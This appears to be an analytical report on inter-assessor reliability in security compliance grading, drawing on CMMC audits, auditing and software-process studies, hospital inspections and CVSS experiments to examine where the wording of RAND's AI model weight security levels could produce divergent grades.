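At Level 2 the contractor writes a system security plan, which describes its systems and how it meets each requirement, and then scores itself. Scores range from −203 to 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points from the maximum, depending on how much harm its absence could do. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to a self-assessment because the contractor generated the score.

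Some contracts require only a self-assessment. For others, CMMC was designed to require the contractor to hire a private assessment organization, which finds each requirement met or not met. A contractor can pass conditionally with 80 percent of the points if the regulation permits the remaining gaps. It then has 180 days to close them before a second assessment.

The Pentagon's assessment center grades each assessment organization against the same 110 requirements before a nonprofit called The Cyber AB authorizes it. The center also carries out all Level 3 assessments.

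The Pentagon has paused its plan to require third-party certification but is keeping self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. It blamed the cost, citing an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. In September it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts. During the pause it relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

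### One requirement, two disputed grades

One of the 110 requirements is to disable identifiers, such as user accounts, after a defined period of inactivity. An intruder who takes over a forgotten account may go unnoticed because nobody else is using it.

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-171A, divides the 110 requirements into 320 determination statements, each a single proposition that an assessor can check. The two for this requirement are that the organization has defined a period of inactivity and that it disables identifiers after that period. If either is false, the requirement is not met. The guide also suggests documents to examine, staff to interview and mechanisms to test, but the assessor chooses among them.

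In early 2024, auditors from the DoD Inspector General's office accompanied assessors from the Pentagon's center to three candidate assessment organizations and watched them apply this requirement. The auditors reviewed the same policies and took part in the interviews. They disputed the center's finding on inactive accounts at two of the three organizations (*Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations*, 2025).

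| | Candidate One | Candidate Two |
|---|---|---|
| Has it defined a period of inactivity? | No | Yes, 90 days |
| Does it disable identifiers after that period? | Administrators regularly looked for unused accounts and disabled them | Its process covered user accounts but not group accounts |
| Center's finding | Met | Met |
| Inspector General's view | Not met | Not met |
| Center's later view | Not met | Met |

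Candidate One had two employees. The center's assessors reasoned that the company would probably never need to disable either account, so it met the intent of the requirement. The auditors replied that the requirement does not depend on headcount and that the company could hire more people. The center's parent agency later conceded the point. The assessors had graded the purpose of the requirement instead of its text. Vague wording does not explain the disagreement, because the first determination statement is explicitly about whether a period has been defined.

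Candidate Two is harder to judge. The auditors defined a group account as one that several people use with shared credentials. The assessors said they had historically treated group accounts as prohibited, so a process for disabling them was unnecessary. The auditors found no such prohibition in SP 800-171 or the department's guidance. The parent agency then defended the grade by saying that the candidate's cloud service did not allow group accounts. It sent no documents to prove this, and the auditors kept their finding.

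The dispute over Candidate Two was partly about which accounts the requirement covered and partly about a fact that neither side had established. The word "group" may also have caused confusion. When the parent agency promised to retrain its assessors, it gave "distribution groups" as its example of a group, which usually means mailing lists, not shared logins. The Inspector General asked the department to clarify the requirement in its assessment guide, but the department declined because it considered the existing text clear.

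The auditors agreed with the center on 328 of 330 findings, or 99.4 percent. But a candidate assessment organization fails if it misses a single requirement, so by the auditors' reading two of the three verdicts were wrong. One verdict was still wrong after the center's partial concession. For the two disputed candidates, kappa would be zero despite 99 percent agreement, because the center had marked every requirement as met.

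Three assessments are too few to estimate an error rate. The auditors also attended the same interviews as the assessors and knew their conclusions, so the 99.4 percent figure probably overstates how often two separate teams would agree.

### A gap of 246 points

A contractor's own score can differ much more from an outside assessor's. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company admitted both facts in a settlement, according to the Justice Department's March 2025 announcement, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

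A score of 104 means at most six requirements were unmet. A score of −142 means the consultant subtracted 252 points, and since no requirement is worth more than five, at least 51 were unmet. The two assessments therefore differ on at least 45 requirements. Ambiguous wording could account for a few of these differences, but hardly for all of them.

The 18 months between the two scores are also a poor explanation for the difference. MORSECORP admitted that at no time from January 2018 to February 2023 had it fully implemented the requirements, including controls whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network. A difference in scope may have contributed. The company had no consolidated plan describing the boundaries of each system until January 2021, the month it reported its score, so the consultant may have examined more systems than the company did.

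Self-interest is the most likely main cause, because the company was grading its own compliance with contracts it was being paid for. The Justice Department alleged that the company knew it did not comply. But the admitted facts do not show how anyone arrived at the score of 104, and a careless assessment could have produced the same number.

MORSECORP's delay in correcting its score mattered more to the settlement that followed. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant and three months after receiving a subpoena. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a lower third-party result.

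The case came to light through a whistleblower's lawsuit. Smaller gaps between self-assessments and independent assessments are less likely to end up in court, so the case doesn't indicate how large the gap typically is.

Surveys provide only weak evidence. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while contractors became less confident that their scores were accurate. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned that survey. MeriTalk describes a study in which 63 percent of contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Companies that pay for an assessment presumably expect to pass, so many of the rest may have graded themselves more generously than the assessor did. But 97 percent had paid for outside help with preparation, so they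 are a poor guide to contractors that assess themselves without help.

Comparing verified scores with the same contractors' own scores would provide far better evidence. The center had assessed 357 organizations, including the department's major prime contractors, by the time the department issued its 2024 regulation. The comparison would need to record the date and scope of both assessments, because otherwise repairs, new systems and changed assessment boundaries would look like disagreements.

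### Two teams at the same contractor

Before CMMC took effect, the Pentagon offered contractors joint assessments that they could later convert into certificates. Inside Cybersecurity says that in the first one, in August 2022, a private assessment organization would examine the contractor and report to the center's parent agency for final approval. The program could have been a good test of inter-assessor reliability, since a private team and a government team were looking at the same contractor.

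The process was not designed to test inter-assessor reliability. Schellman, an assessment firm that took part, recalls that it issued final reports to the contractors, who shared them with the government before the government issued its own formal scores. The government team could therefore see the private team's conclusions before settling its own. Agreement between them might mean that both teams read the evidence the same way, or that one deferred to the other. Schellman also reported that the parties' relationships and responsibilities still needed work.

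The results that companies publicize are of little use for measuring agreement between the two assessment teams, because companies have more reason to announce a perfect score than to reveal that the teams disagreed. For example, DTS (2023), a defense contractor, announced a perfect score of 110 from its joint assessment.

The program could have measured agreement at little extra cost by having each team record its 110 grades before seeing the other team's. The teams could then have discussed the differences and issued one official score. A separate second assessment is much more expensive. GAO cites the department's estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for a single assessment, depending on the type.

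### Quality reviews and appeals

CMMC has two procedures that might catch a wrong grade. One is a review by a certified assessor from the same assessment organization who did not work on the assessment. Before the report goes to the Pentagon, this reviewer must check that it is accurate and follows the guidelines. The reviewer does not grade the contractor again, so if the team never asked about group accounts, the reviewer may find nothing in the report that reveals the omission.

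A contractor can also appeal. Each assessment organization must have an appeals process, and The Cyber AB decides disputes that are escalated beyond it. The Pentagon's center, which grades the assessment organizations, had no formal appeals process until November 2023.

The Inspector General describes one earlier appeal. In December 2022 the center found that a candidate assessment organization had not implemented 23 of the 110 requirements. The candidate appealed in March 2023 and sent a list of the findings it disputed, but no supporting documents. The center reviewed the list and upheld its findings.

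One of the 23 was a requirement to fix vulnerabilities in accordance with risk assessments. The candidate had never done those assessments, so the requirement's wording does not plausibly explain that grade. The candidate had an interest in passing, but without its evidence nobody can tell whether it had a reasonable case on the other 22. The center was also reviewing its own work, so its refusal is not an independent second opinion.

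Neither the Inspector General nor GAO reports how many appeals succeed. Even complete figures would miss errors in contractors' favor, because contractors appeal only when they fail. Candidates One and Two, for example, had no reason to challenge a "met" rating they may not have deserved.

Retesting can find such errors. The Inspector General asked the center to recheck the inactive-account requirement at every assessment organization that the center had already passed. The center's parent agency offered to review a quarter of the assessments from the previous two years, which the Inspector General considered insufficient. The audit includes no results from that review.

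### Are the assessors qualified, and are there enough of them?

The Inspector General's main concern was how The Cyber AB authorized assessment organizations. The auditors examined 11 of the 48 organizations it had authorized by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the 11, and it had not verified that the quality control leads at four were certified. Its chief executive said the leads did not need technical skills, and the Pentagon had communicated the requirement only orally.

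The Cyber AB also failed to check adequately that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. It accepted a matching business email address as proof that an organization employed them. The auditors pointed out that a former employee's address might still be active. They had found the same kind of weakness at Candidates One and Two.

These failures make it more likely that an unqualified person will grade a contractor, but they do not measure disagreement between assessors, because unqualified assessors might all make the same mistake. The two disputed grades came from the Pentagon's own assessors, whom The Cyber AB does not authorize.

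GAO's main concern was whether there would be enough assessors. By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment organizations, and 633 people were certified as assessors. The Pentagon had projected 4,452 private assessments in the program's fourth year, or about 48 per organization. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Overworked assessors might sample fewer records and disagree more often, but GAO did not compare assessors' grades. It mentions consistency only in noting that the organization that certifies assessors checks its exam questions for consistency.

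GAO's own method had a safeguard that the joint assessments lacked. Two analysts independently graded the Pentagon's planning documents as addressing, partially addressing or not addressing each of seven elements. A third analyst decided any case on which they could not agree. GAO does not report how often the third analyst had to decide.

### What 320 determination statements leave open

CMMC's determination statements remove some vagueness of the kind RAND leaves in its measures. For example, SP 800-171 requires organizations to correct system flaws "in a timely manner", and timeliness is a matter of degree, much like RAND's "aggressively up to date". SP 800-171A tells the assessor to check whether the organization has specified a time for correcting flaws and whether it corrects them within that time. Two assessors with the same records should usually agree on both.

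But the contractor chooses the deadline. A company that gives itself 90 days to fix a critical flaw could satisfy both statements, while RAND's example deadline for production systems at SL3 is seven days. A strict assessor might refuse to call 90 days timely, while another might accept it because the guide does not require that judgment. If all assessors accept the 90 days, reliability improves but the network remains exposed. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar point about validity in September 2026: "Compliance doesn't equal security." NIST's Revision 3 treats many choices like this deadline as parameters for organizations to define, but CMMC still uses Revision 2.

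Assessors also cannot tell from determination statements which systems to assess. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in November 2026 complained that the government marks controlled information inconsistently. A company may secure an entire package of data when only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, said that engineering drawings cannot be neatly separated or redacted. If one assessor treats every drawing as controlled and another follows only the markings, they will choose different computers to examine before they apply any determination statement. An AI developer's assessors would have a similar problem with a file that contains only some of a model's weights.

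The assessor must also decide when to stop looking for evidence. For Candidate Two, the cloud provider's terms of service or a simple test might have shown whether group accounts were possible. Nobody produced the terms during the audit, and the assessors considered their evidence sufficient without them.

Finally, assessors still have to choose between following a requirement's text and serving its purpose. CMMC's text has no exemption for a two-person company, but the center's assessors made one anyway. RAND allows departures from its benchmarks, which would give assessors much more freedom to put purpose over text.

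## How far do experts agree when all see the same evidence?

When two CMMC assessors disagree, they may have examined different computers, interviewed different people or stopped gathering evidence at different points. Researchers can rule out these causes by giving every assessor the same evidence. Any disagreement that remains must come from the assessors or the criteria.

### Auditors and an invented payroll

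Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have run experiments in which auditors judge the same evidence. Before deciding how many transactions to check, a financial auditor judges the client's internal controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. In *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, Ashton (1974) had 63 auditors rate the payroll controls in 32 invented cases on a six-point scale. Each case gave yes-or-no answers to the same six questions, some about whether the company divided payroll duties among different people. The correlation between two auditors' ratings averaged 0.70 across all pairs.

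The auditors rated the cases again some weeks later, and their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.81. Ratings from two auditors with identical standards and that much inconsistency would also correlate at about 0.81, so individual inconsistency accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.70 and 1. But a correlation is unaffected by constant differences in strictness, so the auditors may have agreed less than these figures indicate.

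*Descriptive Modeling of Auditors' Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton and Brown, 1980) repeated the experiment with more questions per case and found an average correlation of 0.67. *Internal Control Judgments and Effects of Experience* (Hamilton and Wright, 1982) extended the work to auditors' experience, and Trotman and Wood (1991) later combined such experiments in a meta-analysis. In the United Kingdom, *Internal and external auditors* (Haron, 1996) found more consensus between companies' own auditors and outside auditors than American studies had. Haron thought this was probably because the two British groups had more similar qualifications and backgrounds, but left that explanation for further study.

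These results probably overstate how closely auditors would agree in a real assessment, because each question in the cases had already been answered yes or no, and the auditors only had to weigh the answers. An assessor of model weight security would first have to establish the answers, such as whether one engineer can both approve and carry out a copy of the weights.

Auditors who agree about the controls may still disagree about what to do next. *Internal accounting control evaluation and auditor judgment* (Mock and Turner, 1981) cites an earlier finding of this kind by Edward Joyce. In Mock and Turner's own experiment, auditors read a case and recommended how many items to sample in later tests. They recommended smaller samples when the controls had tested well, but their sample sizes and reasons varied a great deal, and some were willing to rely on a control much more than others. Two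 assessors of an AI developer could likewise accept the same patching records but disagree about whether those records satisfy the SL3 measure.

Matching grades can also hide a disagreement. In *Assessing Control Risk*, Morton and Felix (1990) distinguish agreement in principle, a shared understanding of which evidence to collect and how to weigh it, from agreement in fact, which is giving the same rating. They note that under a 1988 US auditing standard, an auditor could rate a client's control risk at the maximum because the controls were weak, or because strong controls would cost too much to test. A security assessor could similarly grade a measure "not met" because she found a failure or because the developer withheld its records. Morton and Felix also asked practicing auditors to rate one hypothetical client, half using a procedure based on the new standard and half using one based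 on the old standard. Neither procedure clearly produced more agreement, but the samples were small.

### Software processes on a four-grade scale

Software engineering offers a closer match to a graded security measure. ISO/IEC 15504 is an international standard for assessing how well an organization develops and maintains software. In the draft versions that researchers tested in the 1990s, an assessor took one process at a time, such as customer support on a particular project, and graded several of its attributes as not, partially, largely or fully achieved. "Partially" meant some achievement and "largely" meant significant achievement. These definitions leave about as much to judgment as many of RAND's degree words do.

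The researchers followed a common protocol in which assessors attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then graded alone before discussing their grades. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports on 40 cases that two assessors graded this way at Sanofi, a French pharmaceutical company. Across the five attributes, weighted kappa ranged from 0.60, for whether staff documented and controlled the products of their work, to 0.86, for whether the process had suitable people and infrastructure.

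The grades also determined a capability level for each process. To reach level 2, for example, a process had to achieve the level 1 attribute fully and the level 2 attributes at least largely. A one-step disagreement between "largely" and "fully" could therefore lower a process's level by one. The two assessors' weighted kappa for the resulting levels was 0.70.

Simon and colleagues merged "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not" to test whether assessors agree more when they have fewer grades. Kappa did not rise for any of the five attributes, and for one it fell to zero because nearly all of its grades were now the same. Removing "partly met" from a security assessment would simplify the grading, but these results give no reason to expect a higher kappa.

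The two assessors had some advantages that strangers would lack. Where they found the guidance too vague, they wrote their own, splitting the delivery and installation of software into seven steps. They also met to settle their differences before presenting their results. If they met during the week, they may have graded later processes with a shared understanding. The study used only one pair of assessors, and two of its five authors worked for Sanofi.

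El Emam's *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (1998) combines four studies of an earlier draft, covering 70 processes on 19 projects in seven European organizations. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the values below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. El Emam excluded one further process because an assessor had shown extreme bias, which raises the figures slightly. Four more were excluded because both assessors had given the same single grade throughout, which leaves kappa undefined but is perfect agreement. El Emam suggests 0.63 as a target only because half of the earlier assessments had done at least that well. That does not establish how much agreement a contract decision needs, let alone a decision about weight security.

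Agreement also depended on the process and on who the assessors were. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam and two coauthors compared two assessors on 15 kinds of process and found that agreement on six fell below their minimum. Three of the six fell short because the internal or external assessor was systematically biased. A similar bias could affect any scheme that compares an AI developer's self-assessment with an outsider's. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) found generally high agreement on capability ratings but low agreement on one practice.

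El Emam notes that these studies measure the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments, because each assessor heard the answers to the other's questions. Separate interviews would have been more realistic, but they would have cost more, and staff might have learned from the first interview what to say in the second. In a real assessment of weight security, one team might never ask about a backup copy that another team discovers.

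### Hospital inspectors and ten short extracts

Larger groups of assessors can show whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases. In 2013 and 2014, England's Care Quality Commission piloted a new type of inspection in which experts judged hospitals against broad standards instead of a detailed checklist. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, sent the inspectors ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports. For each extract, 286 inspectors chose one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and decided whether it concerned safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership.

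Krippendorff's alpha for individual inspectors was about 0.79 for ratings such as "good" but 0.34 for sorting findings into the five domains. Alpha for the choice of domain was 0.94 on one extract and 0.07 on another. The domains overlapped, so a finding could fit more than one. One inspector observed that a lack of translators makes care less safe, while providing them is responsive to patients and helps make an assessment effective. A security assessor would face the same problem with an unmonitored administrator account, which could count against access control, monitoring or protection from insiders.

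Agreement also varied between extracts, despite the overall figure of 0.79. On one extract, 93 percent of inspectors chose "good". On another, 51 percent chose "requires improvement" and 48 percent chose "good", so two inspectors picked at random would agree about half the time. The overall figure is high because the extracts described care of very different quality and inspectors rarely went outside two neighboring ratings for the same extract. A high overall figure would be little help to a developer close to the boundary of a security level.

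Boyd and colleagues also interviewed inspectors and watched them at work. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors gave better ratings to services that were improving. In one discussion, an inspector asked how a department could be "good" after three serious and preventable errors in six months. A colleague replied that its new safeguards against such errors were the best he had ever seen. Assessors could have the same disagreement about an AI developer that suffered a breach and rebuilt its access controls within months.

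Profession, seniority and experience explained only a small part of the differences. More experience was sometimes associated with more agreement and sometimes with less. Simulated groups of five that decided by majority vote did better than individuals, reaching 0.85 on ratings and 0.55 on domains.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten extracts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.85 is 0.57 to 0.95. The inspectors also judged short passages without context. In a real inspection they would have had days of evidence and a chance to challenge each other, but they would also have seen different wards and spoken to different staff. The study therefore cannot show how reliable the published hospital ratings were.

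### Scoring software vulnerabilities

The most directly relevant experiment concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The payment-card scheme's repair threshold of 4.0 and the convention that a "critical" flaw scores at least 9 both use this scale. A person answers eight multiple-choice questions, and a formula calculates the score from the answers.

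In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues gave written descriptions of four flaws to 196 people who used CVSS in their work. The researchers focused on three of the eight questions. The first is where an attacker can exploit the flaw from, for instance across a network or only on the local machine. The second is whether a user other than the attacker must do something. The third, called "Scope", is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary.

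The last column below is a calculation from the published shares.

| Judgment | Most common answer | Chance that two random users agree |
|---|---|---|
| User action needed, when the victim must click a malicious link | Yes, 76% | 64% |
| User action needed, when the victim only visits an infected page | Yes, 58% | 51% |
| Where an attacker can exploit a flaw in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | about 58% |
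| Where an attacker can exploit a flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | about 52% |
| Scope, for each of five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | about 52% |

The Scope results are the most troubling. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about Scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". Roughly 60 percent of users answered "unchanged" for each of the five flaws. That answer was wrong for two of them according to the official examples, so a majority vote would have graded those two incorrectly.

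The official examples already explained that visiting the infected page counts as user action, but many participants did not seem to know this. About 30 percent had never read the documentation, and a typical assessment took five minutes. Participants who used the documentation while scoring gave more correct answers, but years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference. All personal factors together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in correct answers.

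Some users also chose answers to produce the score they wanted. One participant thought a minor weakness deserved a low score and reached it by "arbitrarily selecting" an answer that implied the attacker needed physical access. An assessor who has already decided that a developer deserves SL3 could likewise judge a doubtful measure to fit that conclusion.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. The researchers report that 68 percent changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed. Of these, 27 rose and 24 fell, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. The pattern looks more like ordinary inconsistency, although the participants may also have learned something or changed their minds about particular flaws.

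These figures do not describe CVSS as a whole. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws that were common and questions that experienced users had called contentious. They also left out the questions that depended most on knowing the affected system, because the descriptions would have been too long. In normal work, several people usually contribute to a score, and more than half of the participants said that coworkers always or often reviewed their scores.

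Even so, assessors who score the same flaw differently, as participants in the experiment did, may also disagree about which updates are critical and therefore fall under RAND's example deadline of two days.

### How people turn words into numbers

The assessors in these experiments had to interpret categories such as "largely achieved" or "good". Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem by asking people what number they associate with a word.

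The best-known work concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns probabilities to certain words in its reports. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, for example, and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates varied widely, partly with readers' own views about climate change, and tended to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended.

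Even when readers could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, they interpreted its probability words differently from the official meanings. Printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence brought readers' estimates closer to each other and to the intended values than the table did, whatever their views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same broad pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). This fits the experience with CVSS, where some users never opened the separate document that contained the definition.

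*Sometimes Frequently Means Seldom* (Pepper and Prytulak, 1974) found that people attached a lower number to a word such as "frequently" when it described something rare than when it described something common. An assessor whose previous clients searched for intruders every quarter could therefore read RAND's SL3 measure "Frequent compromise assessment" as monthly, while one whose clients had hardly ever done so could read it as yearly.

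The participants in these studies were mostly lay readers estimating a number, whereas a security assessor can ask the developer questions and consult other standards. An assessor also starts from a fact, such as two searches a year, and has to decide whether the word in the recommendation covers it. Two assessors with different numbers in mind will still give the same grade if the developer is far above or below both. The research therefore suggests where assessors will disagree, but not how often.

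### Why some tasks produced more agreement

The results below use different statistics, so they cannot be ranked precisely. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce. A value near zero means almost no agreement.

| Task | Assessors | Agreement between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Rating payroll controls (Ashton) | 63 | Average correlation 0.70 |
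| Grading software processes (Simon and colleagues) | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.60 to 0.86 |
| Grading software processes, earlier draft (El Emam) | Two or three per study | Median kappa 0.62 |
| Rating hospital care (Boyd and colleagues) | 286 | Alpha about 0.79 |
| Assigning hospital findings to a domain (Boyd and colleagues) | 286 | Alpha about 0.34 |
| Judging the Scope of a software flaw (Wunder and colleagues) | 196 | Finn's coefficient 0.04 to 0.08 |

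A narrow criterion probably helps assessors agree only if they can recognize the facts that satisfy it. Having few answers to choose from does not explain the high agreement figures. The Scope question has only two possible answers and produced the least agreement, while the four loosely defined grades for software processes produced fairly high agreement. Having only two answers did not help users on the Scope question because they could not tell what counted as a security boundary. The hospital domains had a similar problem, since one finding could reasonably belong to several of them.

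The evidence that a common professional background explains agreement is mixed. Haron's British auditors fit that explanation, but profession mattered little among the hospital inspectors. The effect of shared training is hard to judge from these studies. Attending an official CVSS course had no detectable effect, but only about a dozen participants had taken the course for the current version. The two assessors at Sanofi had recent practice at applying the same criteria together, which may matter more than background or training.

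Agreement seems to depend more on the item being graded than on the kind of person grading it. Agreement among the hospital inspectors ranged from nearly perfect to little better than chance, depending on the extract, and El Emam's kappa values varied widely from one process to another. If the same is true of RAND's measures, a few badly understood ones could produce most of the disagreement.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given several assessors the same evidence about an organization's security controls and compared their grades. The software process studies are probably the best substitute, because their assessors interviewed staff, read documents and awarded partial credit. But those assessors worked side by side on processes that many companies share. RAND's higher levels include measures that few organizations have implemented, so an assessor may have no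 earlier case to compare them with. Assessors may also see different evidence, because developers have good reason to restrict access to details of their defenses. Agreement would therefore probably be lower than in the software studies, although assessors with time to question staff and check doubtful facts could resolve some disputes that a short written case leaves open.

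## Which features of RAND's wording invite divergent grades?

A few badly understood measures may cause most of the disagreement between assessors of an AI developer. Careful readers can identify which measures these are likely to be before anyone visits the developer, because they can often see that a sentence supports two different grades. Researchers have already examined other security standards this way.

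### Reading a standard line by line

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined three American standards for protecting taxpayer information, payment-card data and the electric grid. They assumed that an organization followed every line exactly as written and looked for what could still go wrong.

Six researchers first read the 180-page tax standard separately, and each recorded every phrase that seemed to cause a problem. They then reviewed each other's lists and kept only the problems that everyone accepted. The team split into smaller groups for the other two standards and ended with 148 problems in all. Four outside experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of them, confirmed 36, considered another 10 plausible and rejected three.

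Stevens and colleagues sorted the problems by cause. An "ambiguous specification" is one that readers could interpret differently. An "under-defined process" lacks instructions that people need to carry it out securely. An "unenforceable security control" is one that nobody can enforce as written. A "data vulnerability" will expose sensitive information even if the organization fully complies with the standard, so it threatens validity more than reliability.

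*How to Hack Compliance*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, describes an ambiguity in the payment-card standard. The standard requires organizations to correct the flaws they find in penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify who is responsible. One assessor told the researchers that organizations often put off these repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

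The researchers agreed closely about which parts of the standards had problems. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.815 for the tax standard and about 0.80 for each of the others. They could still disagree about whether a particular organization complied, because two people can agree that a sentence is ambiguous and then choose different meanings when grading. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that another group using the same method might have found different problems.

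RAND did not intend its benchmarks to be read this literally, but a disclaimer may do little to stop assessors from grading its measures word by word. NIST had also insisted that compliance programs were never meant to be checklists, yet all four outside experts had seen auditors use them that way.

### Six kinds of loose wording

A similar reading of RAND's Appendix B finds six features that could lead careful assessors to different grades. The table gives one example of each.

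| Feature | Example | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree word | "Substantial funding" for simulated attacks (SL3) | A budget close to that of a real SL3 attacker | The usual price of a reputable test |
| Indicative value | Sweeps for intruders "frequently (e.g., hourly)" (SL3) | At least once an hour | Several times a day |
| Equivalence clause | Controls "commensurate with" a government cloud standard (SL4) | A counterpart for every control | Similar protection overall |
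| Condition | Enforce policies through code "whenever feasible" (SL3) | Unless technically impossible | Unless too costly or disruptive |
| Uncertain count | "Two independent security layers" (SL3) | Layers that share no component | Two different kinds of defense |
| Label that differs from its description | Data centers "guarded or locked at all times" (SL3) | Two checkpoints on every route, as in Appendix B | One locked door, as the label suggests |

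This classification identifies wording that permits two grades. It does not measure how often assessors would choose different grades, and other readers might reject some of the examples.

### How often is "frequent"?

At SL3, RAND calls for "frequent" compromise assessments, which are searches for signs that an intruder has already broken in, but gives no further detail. An assessor who looks for guidance elsewhere in the appendix will find the word used for intervals that differ by a factor of up to about 500. "Frequent" software updates at SL2 have example deadlines of up to 21 days, guards at SL3 look for intruders "frequently (e.g., hourly)", and staff at SL5 inspect devices "frequently (e.g., weekly)".

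"Routinely" is not much clearer. It means at least once a year for internal security reviews at SL1 and "e.g., monthly" for unauthorized-device sweeps at SL3. The only other clue is SL4's call for "ongoing" compromise assessment, which implies that assessment at SL3 can be less than continuous. An assessor cannot tell whether the minimum is weekly, quarterly or yearly, and may judge by what earlier clients did.

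RAND's description of simulated attacks defines vague terms with other vague terms. The SL3 measure calls for an "elite" external team with "substantial funding", and Appendix B describes the team as "extremely capable", with "significant funding to pull off complicated attacks". An assessor who wants a number could take one from RAND's attacker classes. A cybercrime syndicate can spend up to $1 million on a single SL3 operation, so a team that imitates one arguably needs a similar budget. Another assessor could go by what respected firms charge and pass a developer that paid $100,000.

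The measure on sweeps for intruders gives "hourly" as an example, which is not necessarily a threshold. Suppose guards search the premises every four hours. One assessor could fail the developer because the interval is four times RAND's example. Another could pass the developer, arguing that RAND requires frequent sweeps, that six a day is frequent, and that RAND writes "at least" when it wants a minimum, as it does for annual internal reviews. The text gives the second argument some support, but the argument does not establish a maximum interval, so eight or twelve hours might also be acceptable.

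### What counts as equivalent?

Several of RAND's measures refer to outside standards instead of repeating hundreds of requirements. At SL3, for example, a single measure covers the "measures described by NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent", so one grade depends on all 110 of that standard's requirements, which Pentagon contractors must meet.

Suppose a developer meets 107 of the standard's 110 requirements and has its own substitutes for the other three. A strict assessor might say that "or equivalent" allows only another complete standard, not substitutes for individual requirements. A lenient assessor could point out that RAND mentions "an equivalent alternative" to individual security measures in the same entry. Even if they agree that substitutes are allowed, they must still decide whether each one is good enough.

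Assessors may also use different versions of the standard. RAND's sentence does not specify one, but its footnote cites Revision 2. An assessor who always works from the newest edition would instead use Revision 3, which leaves more choices to the organization.

RAND's reference to CMMC Level 3 has a similar problem. The label is "Future implementation of measures described by CMMC 2.0 Level 3", because the Pentagon was still writing the requirements. RAND expected the finished version to be useful against persistent non-state attackers. The Pentagon then established the program in its 2024 regulation. An assessor in 2026 could conclude that the developer must now meet the 24 additional Level 3 requirements, which would make SL3 harder to meet even though RAND's wording has not changed. Another could object that RAND expressed only an expectation about a text it had not seen.

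At SL4, the label calls for "compliance" with FedRAMP High, the US government's security requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. But the description in the appendix calls for controls "commensurate with" those requirements and adds that the developer does not necessarily need certification. An assessor who used only the label could reasonably demand more than one who read the description.

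The SL5 measure on protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information is even harder to check. RAND cites published specifications for secure rooms but advises consulting government bodies for the full requirements. It also says the developer does not need government accreditation. One assessor might pass a developer whose rooms match the public specifications, while another might refuse to grade the measure without seeing the full requirements, which a private assessor may be unable to obtain.

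A requirement for equivalent security can also extend an assessment to other companies. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have "security commensurate with that of the organization". This could mean that a small software supplier must meet SL3 itself, including the rules on guards and security team size, or that its protection must be proportionate to its access. The first reading would require something close to a separate SL3 assessment of every such supplier.

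One of RAND's requirements cites a security level that does not exist. At SL5, a developer can store weights in specialized tamperproof hardware, and RAND requires the enclosure to conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that carry out encryption and protect its keys. It has only four levels, according to the abstract of *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019).

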